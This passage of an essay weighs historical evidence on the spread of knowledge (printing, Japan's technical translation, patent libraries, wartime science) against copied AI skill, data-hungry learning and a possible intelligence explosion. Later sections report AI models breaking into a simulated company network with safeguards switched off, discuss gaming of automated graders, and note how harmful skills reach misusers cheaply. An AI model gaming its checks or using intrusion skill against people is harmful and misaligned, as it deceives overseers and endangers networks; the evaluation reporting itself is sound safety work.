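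Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance mattered. Presses had reached more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480, so most places had one within reach well before 1500. Zhao also simulated events that spread from a random point. Distance from a different, irrelevant point seemed to explain them in 94 percent of trials, because nearby places tend to have similar outcomes. Dittmar had partly anticipated this problem by repeating the analysis with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. Even so, the smaller estimate is safer because it doesn't depend on distance.

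Neither figure measures how much Europe as a whole gained. Deaths outnumbered births in cities, so cities grew by attracting migrants. Some of the gain in printing cities may therefore have come at the expense of other places. Economists had found no effect of printing on national productivity or income.

The benefit was also concentrated in ports. In a smaller group of cities with longer records, the populations of ports with an early press multiplied between 1500 and 1600 by a factor about four times as large as in other ports. That figure rests on only 16 ports with presses. Elsewhere the advantage was about 10 percent and could have been due to chance. Dittmar argues that ports gained more because merchants with access to cheap shipping could benefit most from the hundreds of manuals that printers sold on currency conversion, interest and bookkeeping.

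### Useful books and the people who read them

Western European cities tended to grow faster after they had printed more books, according to *Knowledge and Growth* (Queiró 2018). The study matched 5.5 million library records of books printed between 1450 and 1800 to cities in ten countries. It compared each city with itself at different times, so a permanent advantage such as a good harbour can't explain the results. The link with growth was strongest for books on technology and finance, as we would expect if books helped cities grow by spreading useful knowledge. Books on religion and literature, which made up most of the output, had no reliable link with growth.

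That pattern makes it less likely that book production simply reflected wealth or literacy. But only 12 percent of the books had a recorded subject, and printers responded to local demand. Merchants who already expected to expand might have bought more books on finance, and growth would then have followed the books without being caused by them.

In eighteenth-century France, a small group of well-informed readers seems to have mattered more for later growth than widespread literacy. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, used a list of more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work, in 193 French cities. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once France began to industrialise, and Queiró notes that they had not done so before. Literacy was higher in more developed places but did not predict growth. Squicciarini and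 Voigtländer also linked a survey of French firms in the 1840s to British patents, and found that these knowledgeable elites raised productivity in industries with innovative technology.

The main doubt is that the subscriptions show where educated people lived, and those people may also have had money to invest and useful contacts. The study is therefore better evidence about who could use new knowledge than about the effects of cheaper books.

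In many comparisons of historical places, standard statistical methods can make a coincidence look like strong evidence because neighbouring places often resemble each other closely (Conley and Kelly, 2024, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*). A hundred towns in a few similar regions may provide little more evidence than the regions themselves.

### Apprentices who learned outside the family

Before industrialisation, most craft skill passed directly from person to person. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018), in *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, built a model in which young people learn as apprentices, and institutions such as families, clans and guilds determine whom they can learn from. They argue that European guilds let knowledge spread further than in regions where people learned mostly within extended families or clans. Journeymen, who had finished an apprenticeship and often travelled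 to work for other masters, carried it further still.

A journeyman who moved could carry one family's improvement to other workshops, while a clan might keep an improvement to itself for generations. This resembles Henrich's point that a population benefits from its best practitioner only if people can copy someone other than a parent. But Europe and the parts of the world it is compared with also differed in government, trade and much else. The model shows how apprenticeship could explain Europe's lead, which is weaker evidence than measuring how much of the lead it did explain.

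Printing itself spread through personal contact, because early printers kept secret the mixture of lead, tin and antimony needed to cast good type. Dittmar reports that the first known published instructions appeared in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg's press. Dittmar also thinks printed books did less to spread industrial technology than to spread commercial skills, because industrial technology depended heavily on skilled workers who moved from place to place.

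### Japan's translation of technical knowledge

In about two decades, Japan made a large body of technical knowledge available in Japanese. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of the books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 books were in Arabic, and few were in Japanese. The founder of Japan's first modern cotton mill, which opened in 1867, had to spend a year getting an English book on spinning translated into Dutch, which he could read.

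Western technical books were hard to translate into Japanese because the language had no words for many of the machines they described. The government paid for dictionaries that gave foreign terms standard Japanese equivalents. For "telegraph", one translator combined the characters for "electric" and "message". The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000. Translators had translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 percent by 1896.

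To test whether the books contributed to this growth, Juhász and colleagues compared industries. Their measure of how much an industry could gain from British inventions was the similarity between the wording of its technical manuals and that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. In its basic form, the calculation is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

a and b list how often each word appears in the two sets of texts, a · b is the sum of the products of matching counts, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the lists as vectors. Suppose the patents use "steam", "iron" and "wood" 4, 3 and 0 times. A cotton manual with counts of 3, 4 and 0 has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A charcoal manual with counts of 0, 3 and 4 has a similarity of only 9/25, or 0.36.

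In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The link appeared only after Japan had built up its technical literature. On average, the pattern didn't appear in other poor regions, which had no such literature in their own languages, but a weaker version appeared in regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian.

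The main reason for doubt is that Japan invested in much more than books. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided 9,506 person-years of training. One Japanese purchasing agent called such an instructor a "live machine" who had to accompany the "dead machine" that arrived by ship. Japan also sent students abroad. The share of boys enrolled in elementary school rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890. A new land tax paid for much of this.

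Juhász and colleagues reply that many of the main reforms were in place by 1875, well before exports began to grow rapidly. That argument is stronger for tax and banking than for education, because children who started school in the 1870s would have reached the workforce in the 1880s, around the time the books arrived. The industries that could learn most from British books could presumably also learn most from British engineers. The comparison with other countries makes it likely that translation mattered, but it can't fully separate the effect of the books from that of the teachers who helped people use them. Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary for industrialisation but was not sufficient.

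### Patent libraries, cheap reprints and a scientific boycott

Before the internet, American inventors could read patents at special libraries, and the patent office opened more of them after 1975. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) found that patenting near a new library rose by 8 to 20 percent relative to similar regions. Inventors drew more on ideas from other regions, and the effect was strongest in technologies whose patents contained more useful information.

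Patenting may have risen near the libraries because they opened where inventors were already becoming more active, or because staff who helped people find patents also encouraged them to file their own. An earlier version of the study by Furman and colleagues (2018) provides evidence against the first explanation, because the advantage of having a library nearby disappeared once people could read patents online. It also found that more local businesses and jobs appeared after a library opened, so the effect was probably not limited to extra patent filings.

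The Second World War made some scientific books cheaper. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights. According to a Cato Institute brief, it then issued six-month licences that let American publishers print exact copies of the books, but sold no permanent rights. Biasi and Moser report in an early version of *Effects of Copyrights on Science* that prices fell by 25 percent. Citations by English-language authors then rose by 0.202 a year per book compared with Swiss books in the same fields, according to the American Economic Association's summary. This was a 67 percent increase, but the starting level was so low that it amounted to one extra citation per book about every five years.

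In the published study, Biasi and Moser (2021) attribute the increase to scientists at less wealthy institutions, who could now afford the books and build on them. The main complication is that the war may have given American scientists new reasons to read German research in particular. Biasi and Moser also compared citations in English with citations in other languages, which helps to rule out a worldwide rise in interest in the German books, but not a rise specific to English-speaking countries.

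The First World War, by contrast, reduced access to research. Fighting, and then a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies, cut researchers off from colleagues on the other side. According to LSE's summary of the research, this break helped economists separate the effect of access from that of scientists' ability. Papers that cite the best recent work are more likely to become influential, but that may be because the best scientists mostly read and cite one another. The war cut scientists off from foreign research for reasons that had little to do with how good they were.

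*Frontier knowledge and scientific production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Scientists who lost access to foreign research became less productive, and fewer of the new scientific terms they introduced later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Scientists cut off from foreign journals probably also lost letters, visits and collaborators, so it is hard to separate the value of reading from the value of contact. War service and shortages also hurt science, but they would explain the result only if they did more harm to scientists who relied on foreign research.

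### Longer training and falling research productivity

If access to knowledge helps researchers this much, cheaper information might be expected to speed up research steadily. Since the 1930s, however, the United States has needed more and more researchers to keep its economy growing at a similar rate. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes, divide the growth of an economy into two parts:

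growth = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5 percent a year. Keeping growth constant would therefore require eight times the original research effort after 39 years.

One possible reason is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, Jones (2009) argues that they respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Someone who retires at 65 and starts research at 30 instead of 25 loses 5 of 40 working years. Narrower specialists can do less alone, so they need larger teams. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) tested six predictions of the theory on data about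 individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all of them.

Cheap books don't remove this burden, because a student still has to read and understand them. They may add to it by making more knowledge available. But a field doesn't always need its old knowledge. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that astronomers who adopted Copernicus's model could ignore most of the elaborate geometry of the system it replaced. Research effort could also be rising because scientific institutions waste it, or because turning good ideas into products has become harder.

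The essay shows that the burden need not grow in every field, but it doesn't explain away Jones's evidence on inventors. Several causes could explain Bloom's estimate. The estimate suggests that better access to existing knowledge has not been enough to offset whatever is making progress harder, though research productivity might have fallen faster without cheaper information.

### What carries over to copied AI skill

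Copying a trained model is a much larger change than any of these. Printing cut the price of a book by two thirds, but readers still had to do all the work of learning, whereas a copied model has the skill as soon as it runs. So the historical estimates can't simply be scaled up. They are more useful for showing what else people needed before knowledge made a difference.

Each new copy of a model needs no time to learn, whereas learners' time was one of Japan's largest expenses. A developer could run thousands of copies of an engineering model without first building schools or hiring instructors for each one. The burden of knowledge should also be lighter for copies. Training each generation of models may cost more as knowledge grows, but the developer pays for it once and can train the same model in many fields. A human team has to divide those fields among specialists who each need their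 own education.

Copies of a model also don't need the equivalent of Gutenberg's travelling apprentices, except for skill that the model never learned. If the details of a manufacturing process exist only in the habits of a few workers, somebody still has to record those workers, question them or let the model practise the process.

Experiments and materials will often limit what copied skill can achieve. In an early version of their paper, Biasi and Moser found that cheap books helped particularly in mathematics, where research depends more on people than on equipment. AI copies can start on a proof at once, but copies working in chemistry have to share laboratories and wait for reactions to finish. If a project takes four years of learning and six of experiments, removing all the learning makes it only 1.7 times faster. Better skill might also reduce the number of experiments needed, but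 would rarely eliminate them.

The break in scientific contact during and after the First World War suggests that access to the best work is especially valuable. Copying makes the best model as easy to spread as a mediocre one, provided its owner allows it. A company that keeps its weights secret can withdraw access at short notice, much as the boycott cut scientists off from foreign research. Readers of printed books had different backgrounds, so they could combine new ideas with different local knowledge. Identical copies of a model can't add that variety unless their users supply it.

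People also have to want the knowledge and be able to act on it. For much of the period before 1850, Japan's rulers punished the import of most foreign books with death, and in the 1870s many parents saw no use in sending their children to school. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that countries have on average adopted new technologies 45 years after their invention. In 1911, about a century after Britain had mechanised spinning, Britain and the United States still had 61 percent of the world's factory spindles for cotton. Copied AI skill could shorten the part of such delays spent learning to run a mill, but the owner would still have to raise the money, build the mill and find customers for the yarn.

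## Whether copying makes up for data-hungry learning

A model can learn a skill very inefficiently and still be worth training, because the developer can spread the cost of training over every later use. This works well for widely needed skills with plenty of examples, but badly for skills that are rarely needed or that a model can practise only slowly in the real world. Dangerous skills vary in how easily a model can practise them.

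### Spreading the cost of training

Suppose that adding a skill to a model costs $100 million, most of it for experts' examples and for the computing power to practise on them. The training cost of each use is then

cost per use = $100 million ÷ number of uses

A learning method that costs $100 million in total works out to 10 cents per use over a billion uses, and $1 million per use over a hundred. A better method might need only a hundredth of the data and cost $1 million in total. The table compares the two methods, using invented figures throughout.

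| Number of uses | Training cost per use, data-hungry method | Training cost per use, better method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $0.10 | $0.001 |
| 1 million | $100 | $1 |
| 100 | $1 million | $10,000 |

With a billion uses, the better method saves less than 10 cents per use, which customers would hardly notice. With a million uses, if a person would do the same job for $50, the choice of method could determine whether the skill is worth teaching at all. So copying makes up for the cost of inefficient learning only when people want the skill often enough.

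Patel thinks the revenue of AI companies shows how valuable it is to teach models common office tasks. He is less sure about jobs where people face problems every day that are unlike anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and in June 2026 he said he would bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the time.

### Epoch AI's case for increasing returns

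Epoch AI makes a stronger argument, that a developer who doubles its computing power can more than double what its AI produces. The extra power can train a better model as well as run more copies of it. Let T be the computing power that goes into training a model, I the computing power that goes into running it, and f(T, I) the output. Epoch AI assumes that twice as many copies of a given model do twice the work:

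f(T, I) = g(T) · I

Here g(T) is what the model produces per unit of running compute. Epoch AI also assumes that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other without changing the output. For any x,

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

If c is 1, a model can match one trained with ten times as much compute by using ten times as much compute when it runs, for example by trying each problem several times and keeping the best answer. Distilling a large model into a small one instead adds compute during training to reduce the compute needed in use.

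Setting x equal to T gives

f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c) = g(1) · I · T^c

Since g(1) is a constant, output grows as I · T^c. Doubling both kinds of compute then gives

(2I) · (2T)^c = 2^(1+c) · I · T^c

Epoch AI estimates c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and uses c = 1 in its own example. At that value, output grows fourfold, compared with 2.8 times if c were 0.5. The table gives compute in units of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

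| Model | Training compute | Running compute | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In practice, the trade-off works only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. The result can still hold, because a developer can increase both kinds of compute together and keep their ratio within that range. But the increasing returns must end at some point, because even the best-trained model needs at least one arithmetic operation to write a token. Epoch AI therefore expects that, for each task, training beyond some level makes no real difference. The argument also doesn't account for prices, which may fall when AI produces four times as much of something.

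Epoch AI goes on to imagine an economy in which AIs make computer chips and put every new chip to work. K is the number of chips, and a fraction q of them do training while the rest make more chips. In suitable units,

dK/dt = (1 − q) · K · T^c  and  dT/dt = q · K

The growth rate of K is (1 − q) · T^c, which rises as training accumulates. Epoch AI says informally that T doubles whenever K does, which overstates the effect. Dividing one equation by the other shows that K eventually becomes proportional to T^(1+c). If c is 1, each doubling of K raises its growth rate by about 40 percent, not 100 percent. Growth still accelerates, but only if chips never wear out and nothing else runs short.

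Data is one input that could run short, and the formula has no separate term for it. A developer can spend more compute on training by enlarging the model or by giving it more to read and practise. If only a few hundred examples of a skill exist, and the model can't generate its own through practice, the extra compute soon stops helping with that skill, and c in effect falls towards zero. At c = 0, doubling both kinds of compute only doubles output, which the developer could get by running twice as many copies. Epoch AI's result is therefore most convincing for skills with abundant data.

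### Firms made of copied workers

Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar economic argument about whole companies. Because thousands of copies would share the cost of training, a firm could give its AI workers doctoral-level knowledge of every relevant field and a detailed understanding of the firm's own systems. It could duplicate a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Copies of a single AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The central model would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned.

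A successful firm could also copy itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who points out that today's companies can't do this because they consist of people. That may be why the best-run company doesn't copy itself until it dominates every market.

Patel starts from AI that can already do almost anything a person can, so his scenario addresses what copying would add once AI has those skills, not whether data-hungry learners will acquire them. He also expects merging to damage skills far less than it does today.

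The firms Patel describes would still compete over data. He says that General Motors could hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it wanted, or copy AI equivalents of them, and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving it was trained on. If any firm can copy skilled workers cheaply, knowledge that rivals can't get becomes more valuable.

### Skills with few examples

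Copying a model spreads only what it has already learned, so it can't supply a skill the model lacks. In Patel's example, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI to do complex, open-ended work with one.

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between too little data, poor-quality data, and no data at all on some part of a job. A collection of finished financial models, for instance, doesn't show how an analyst builds one in a spreadsheet. A developer can pay people to record the missing steps, and Forethought thinks this could be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

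That works for jobs that thousands of people do in much the same way. If only one person knows how a particular factory handles its orders, an AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice, and few other firms could use what it learned. A similar problem arises when a skill goes out of date. If a new set of tax rules applies for one year, the developer has to recover the whole cost of teaching them to the AI from that year's use.

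Many companies also forbid AI developers to train on their data. Forethought expects AI companies to pay well for the data, or to offer each firm a private version of the model. One firm's use of a private version would then have to cover the cost of training it.

Even a generous price might not persuade companies to sell their data. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry in which three companies supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's yearly profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company can demand $4 because the others can't do without it. The two sellers are left with $1 between them instead of the $2 they made before. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would have done better by holding out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, but the example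 shows how valuable data could stay off the market even though everyone would gain from a fair deal.

### The paradigm tax

Scarce examples could slow AI research too. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own software faster and faster without extra chips. Forethought thinks such an explosion is possible, but expects data-hungry learning to slow it through what the essay calls the paradigm tax.

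Today's language models have learned a great deal about the Transformer, the type of network they are built on, because people have written so much about it, including tutorials, forum answers and working code as well as the original paper. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such body of text will exist. A good human researcher could learn the new technique from a few papers, but a model that learns as inefficiently as today's could not. It might therefore be worse than people at using methods it had invented itself, even if it matched them at using the methods it inherited.

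A developer can meet a model's need for many examples of a new technique by having models write a large and varied set showing it in use. This takes computing power, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human writing. Models can also practise the technique. Forethought notes that people have to learn a new technique too, and none of them will have ten years' experience of it, while thousands of copies of a model can practise it in parallel.

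Forethought thinks progress would still accelerate, mainly because every new technique starts with no existing body of text to learn from, so a data shortage would slow every step. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage makes each step take 50 percent longer, they take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still much quicker than the first.

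This argument depends on the handicap staying about the same size. If the later techniques were so unfamiliar that the second step took six times as long instead of one and a half times, both steps would last six months and the acceleration would disappear. Nobody has measured how the handicap changes, since no AI system has yet gone through such a sequence of inventions. It could also shrink, and it will no longer apply once models can learn new ideas from a few examples.

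Forethought expects another slowdown when AI becomes better than the best human experts, because they can then no longer supply better examples than the model's own. The model would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by solving hard problems whose answers it can check. Forethought would be surprised if these shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is an informed guess, and the essay includes no measurements to support it.

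### Practice that only the world can provide

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data centre full of AI researchers couldn't become good at most things by working in isolation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. An isolated AI might keep raising its test scores without getting better at the work the tests are supposed to represent. Reed reports that, on one popular test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept.

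Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. The internet contains the actual work of programming, because code is text, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't solve this, he says, because a model that needs a thousandth as much data still learns nothing if the relevant data doesn't exist. He admits that he is partly guessing about what data the companies hold.

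Simulated practice might fill the gap, but Reed doubts that a simulation can include information nobody has yet. A company finds out whether customers want a product by offering it to them. Even Patel, who expects firms of copied workers to plan very efficiently, thinks they would need profits and losses to keep their plans realistic.

Forethought replies that a method of learning can transfer to new subjects even when a trained network does not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero learned both games with the same method. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use it for theoretical physics. So AI researchers could develop an efficient learner on digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as an unfamiliar video game or a badly designed government computer system. They could then use it to learn real jobs. Reed doubts that they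 could recognise a good general learner without real problems to test it on.

Reed is probably right that AI would need contact with the world to learn many jobs, and Forethought agrees that real tasks require real data. They disagree mainly about how much contact AI would need. Reed's claim that there is no data seems too strong, because people learn much about an unfamiliar job from descriptions and then need only modest practice. Forethought guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

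Copying speeds up some of this contact. If a developer could pool the lessons, a thousand copies in a thousand offices would collect a thousand years of experience in one year. But copying can't shorten a wait that is part of the task, such as the five years it takes to see whether a five-year business plan succeeds.

### Network intrusion and laboratory biology

Breaking into computer networks suits a data-hungry learner. A developer can run many simulated networks at once, let a model attack them, and have a program check whether each attack reached its target. When an attempt fails, the software can restore the network and the model can try again. The skill the model learns this way is also close to the real one, because a real network is software too.

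Current models are already very good at breaking into computer networks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that specialists had reviewed the network's security and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. No model had completed even the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

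The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that apply to public users. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. However much the model cost to train, another attempt costs very little, as the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

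In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones in a test on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 percent, respectively. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. The test did not measure how the models learned, so it is an inference that large-scale practice explains the improvement.

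Laboratory biology is much harder to practise in this way. Cells take days to grow, materials cost money, and a failed experiment may not show what went wrong. Much of the skill is also manual. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

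The result fits the idea that copied knowledge is of limited use when a person still has to acquire a manual skill. Collins found something similar when physicists couldn't build a laser from published papers. But a trial that finds no significant difference could still have missed a worrying effect. If researchers split 153 people into two equal groups, and about half of each group would succeed without help, AI would have to raise the success rate by roughly 16 percentage points for the difference to be significant by the usual standard.

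The trial also can't show how much later models would help the same novices. In the intrusion test, one model failed every time and its successors succeeded in every completed run, so a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Because the trial tested novices, it also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skill and might lack only a piece of knowledge.

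The two cases differ in other ways besides how easy the skills are to practise. The intrusion models were over a year newer and worked alone, whereas the biology models advised people. So the contrast is consistent with the idea that models first master the skills they can practise and check on a computer, but it can't prove it.

The expense of training doesn't offer much protection against misuse, because the person who misuses a model doesn't have to pay for its training. By the earlier arithmetic, nobody would spend $100 million to teach a model a skill for a hundred crimes. But companies have good reasons to teach models to find security flaws and help with drug research, and their ordinary customers cover the cost. When a harmful skill overlaps with a profitable one, a person who wants to misuse it can get it for almost nothing.

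### Whether AI could invent a more efficient learner

Data-hungry AI might invent a way to learn from less data. Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether this would work. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the necessary new methods to arrive quickly, since people show that efficient learning is possible.

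Forethought sees several ways AI could come to learn from as few examples as people do. Researchers could improve the current training method or replace it with a very different one. They could also build on the learning that models already do within a conversation, which takes far fewer examples than training. Or a model could turn a small amount of real experience into a large amount of practice material. Forethought is unsure whether better training methods alone would match people, but expects some combination of these approaches to succeed.

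Improving sample efficiency suits automated research in some ways. A program can measure it by training a small model on a fixed amount of data and testing the result. Many copies of an AI can try different ideas, and a single success is enough because developers can use the new method in every later model. But improvements that help small models often fade in larger ones, so new methods still need expensive tests on large models.

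OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence of how close AI is to doing such research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

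That is very fast progress for seven months. But inventing a new way of learning probably takes many such tasks in a row, along with good judgement about which ones to attempt. If a project needed ten tasks and an agent had a 46 percent chance at each, it would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. With five independent tries at each task and a reliable way to recognise success, the chance of completing all ten rises to 62 percent. Real copies would do worse because they tend to fail at the same things. People can also step in when an agent gets stuck, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

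Judgement about what to try may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. Forethought accepts that data showing good research taste is scarce, and that this could delay automation. A reader of Forethought's essay argued that taste also has to keep up with a changing field, which requires efficient learning. If so, an accelerating intelligence explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which data is scarce, at least until AI as a whole contributes as much as human researchers.

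Progress also depends on how quickly research gets harder. Eth and Davidson compare the growth of AI software's efficiency with the growth in research effort behind it. A simple version of their comparison is

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Once AI does the research, better software also means more research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the improvements get smaller. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, but they warn that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments AI can run and that training each new model may take months. Forethought notes that progress might be only half as fast without growing compute, which would halve r. If r were 1.5, for example, it would fall to 0.75, and progress would slow down even with plentiful data.

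If researchers did build an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, many more skills would be worth teaching it, including some that would be used only a few hundred times. It would still need practice in a laboratory to become good at the work there, perhaps as much as a student gets, but only one copy would need that practice.
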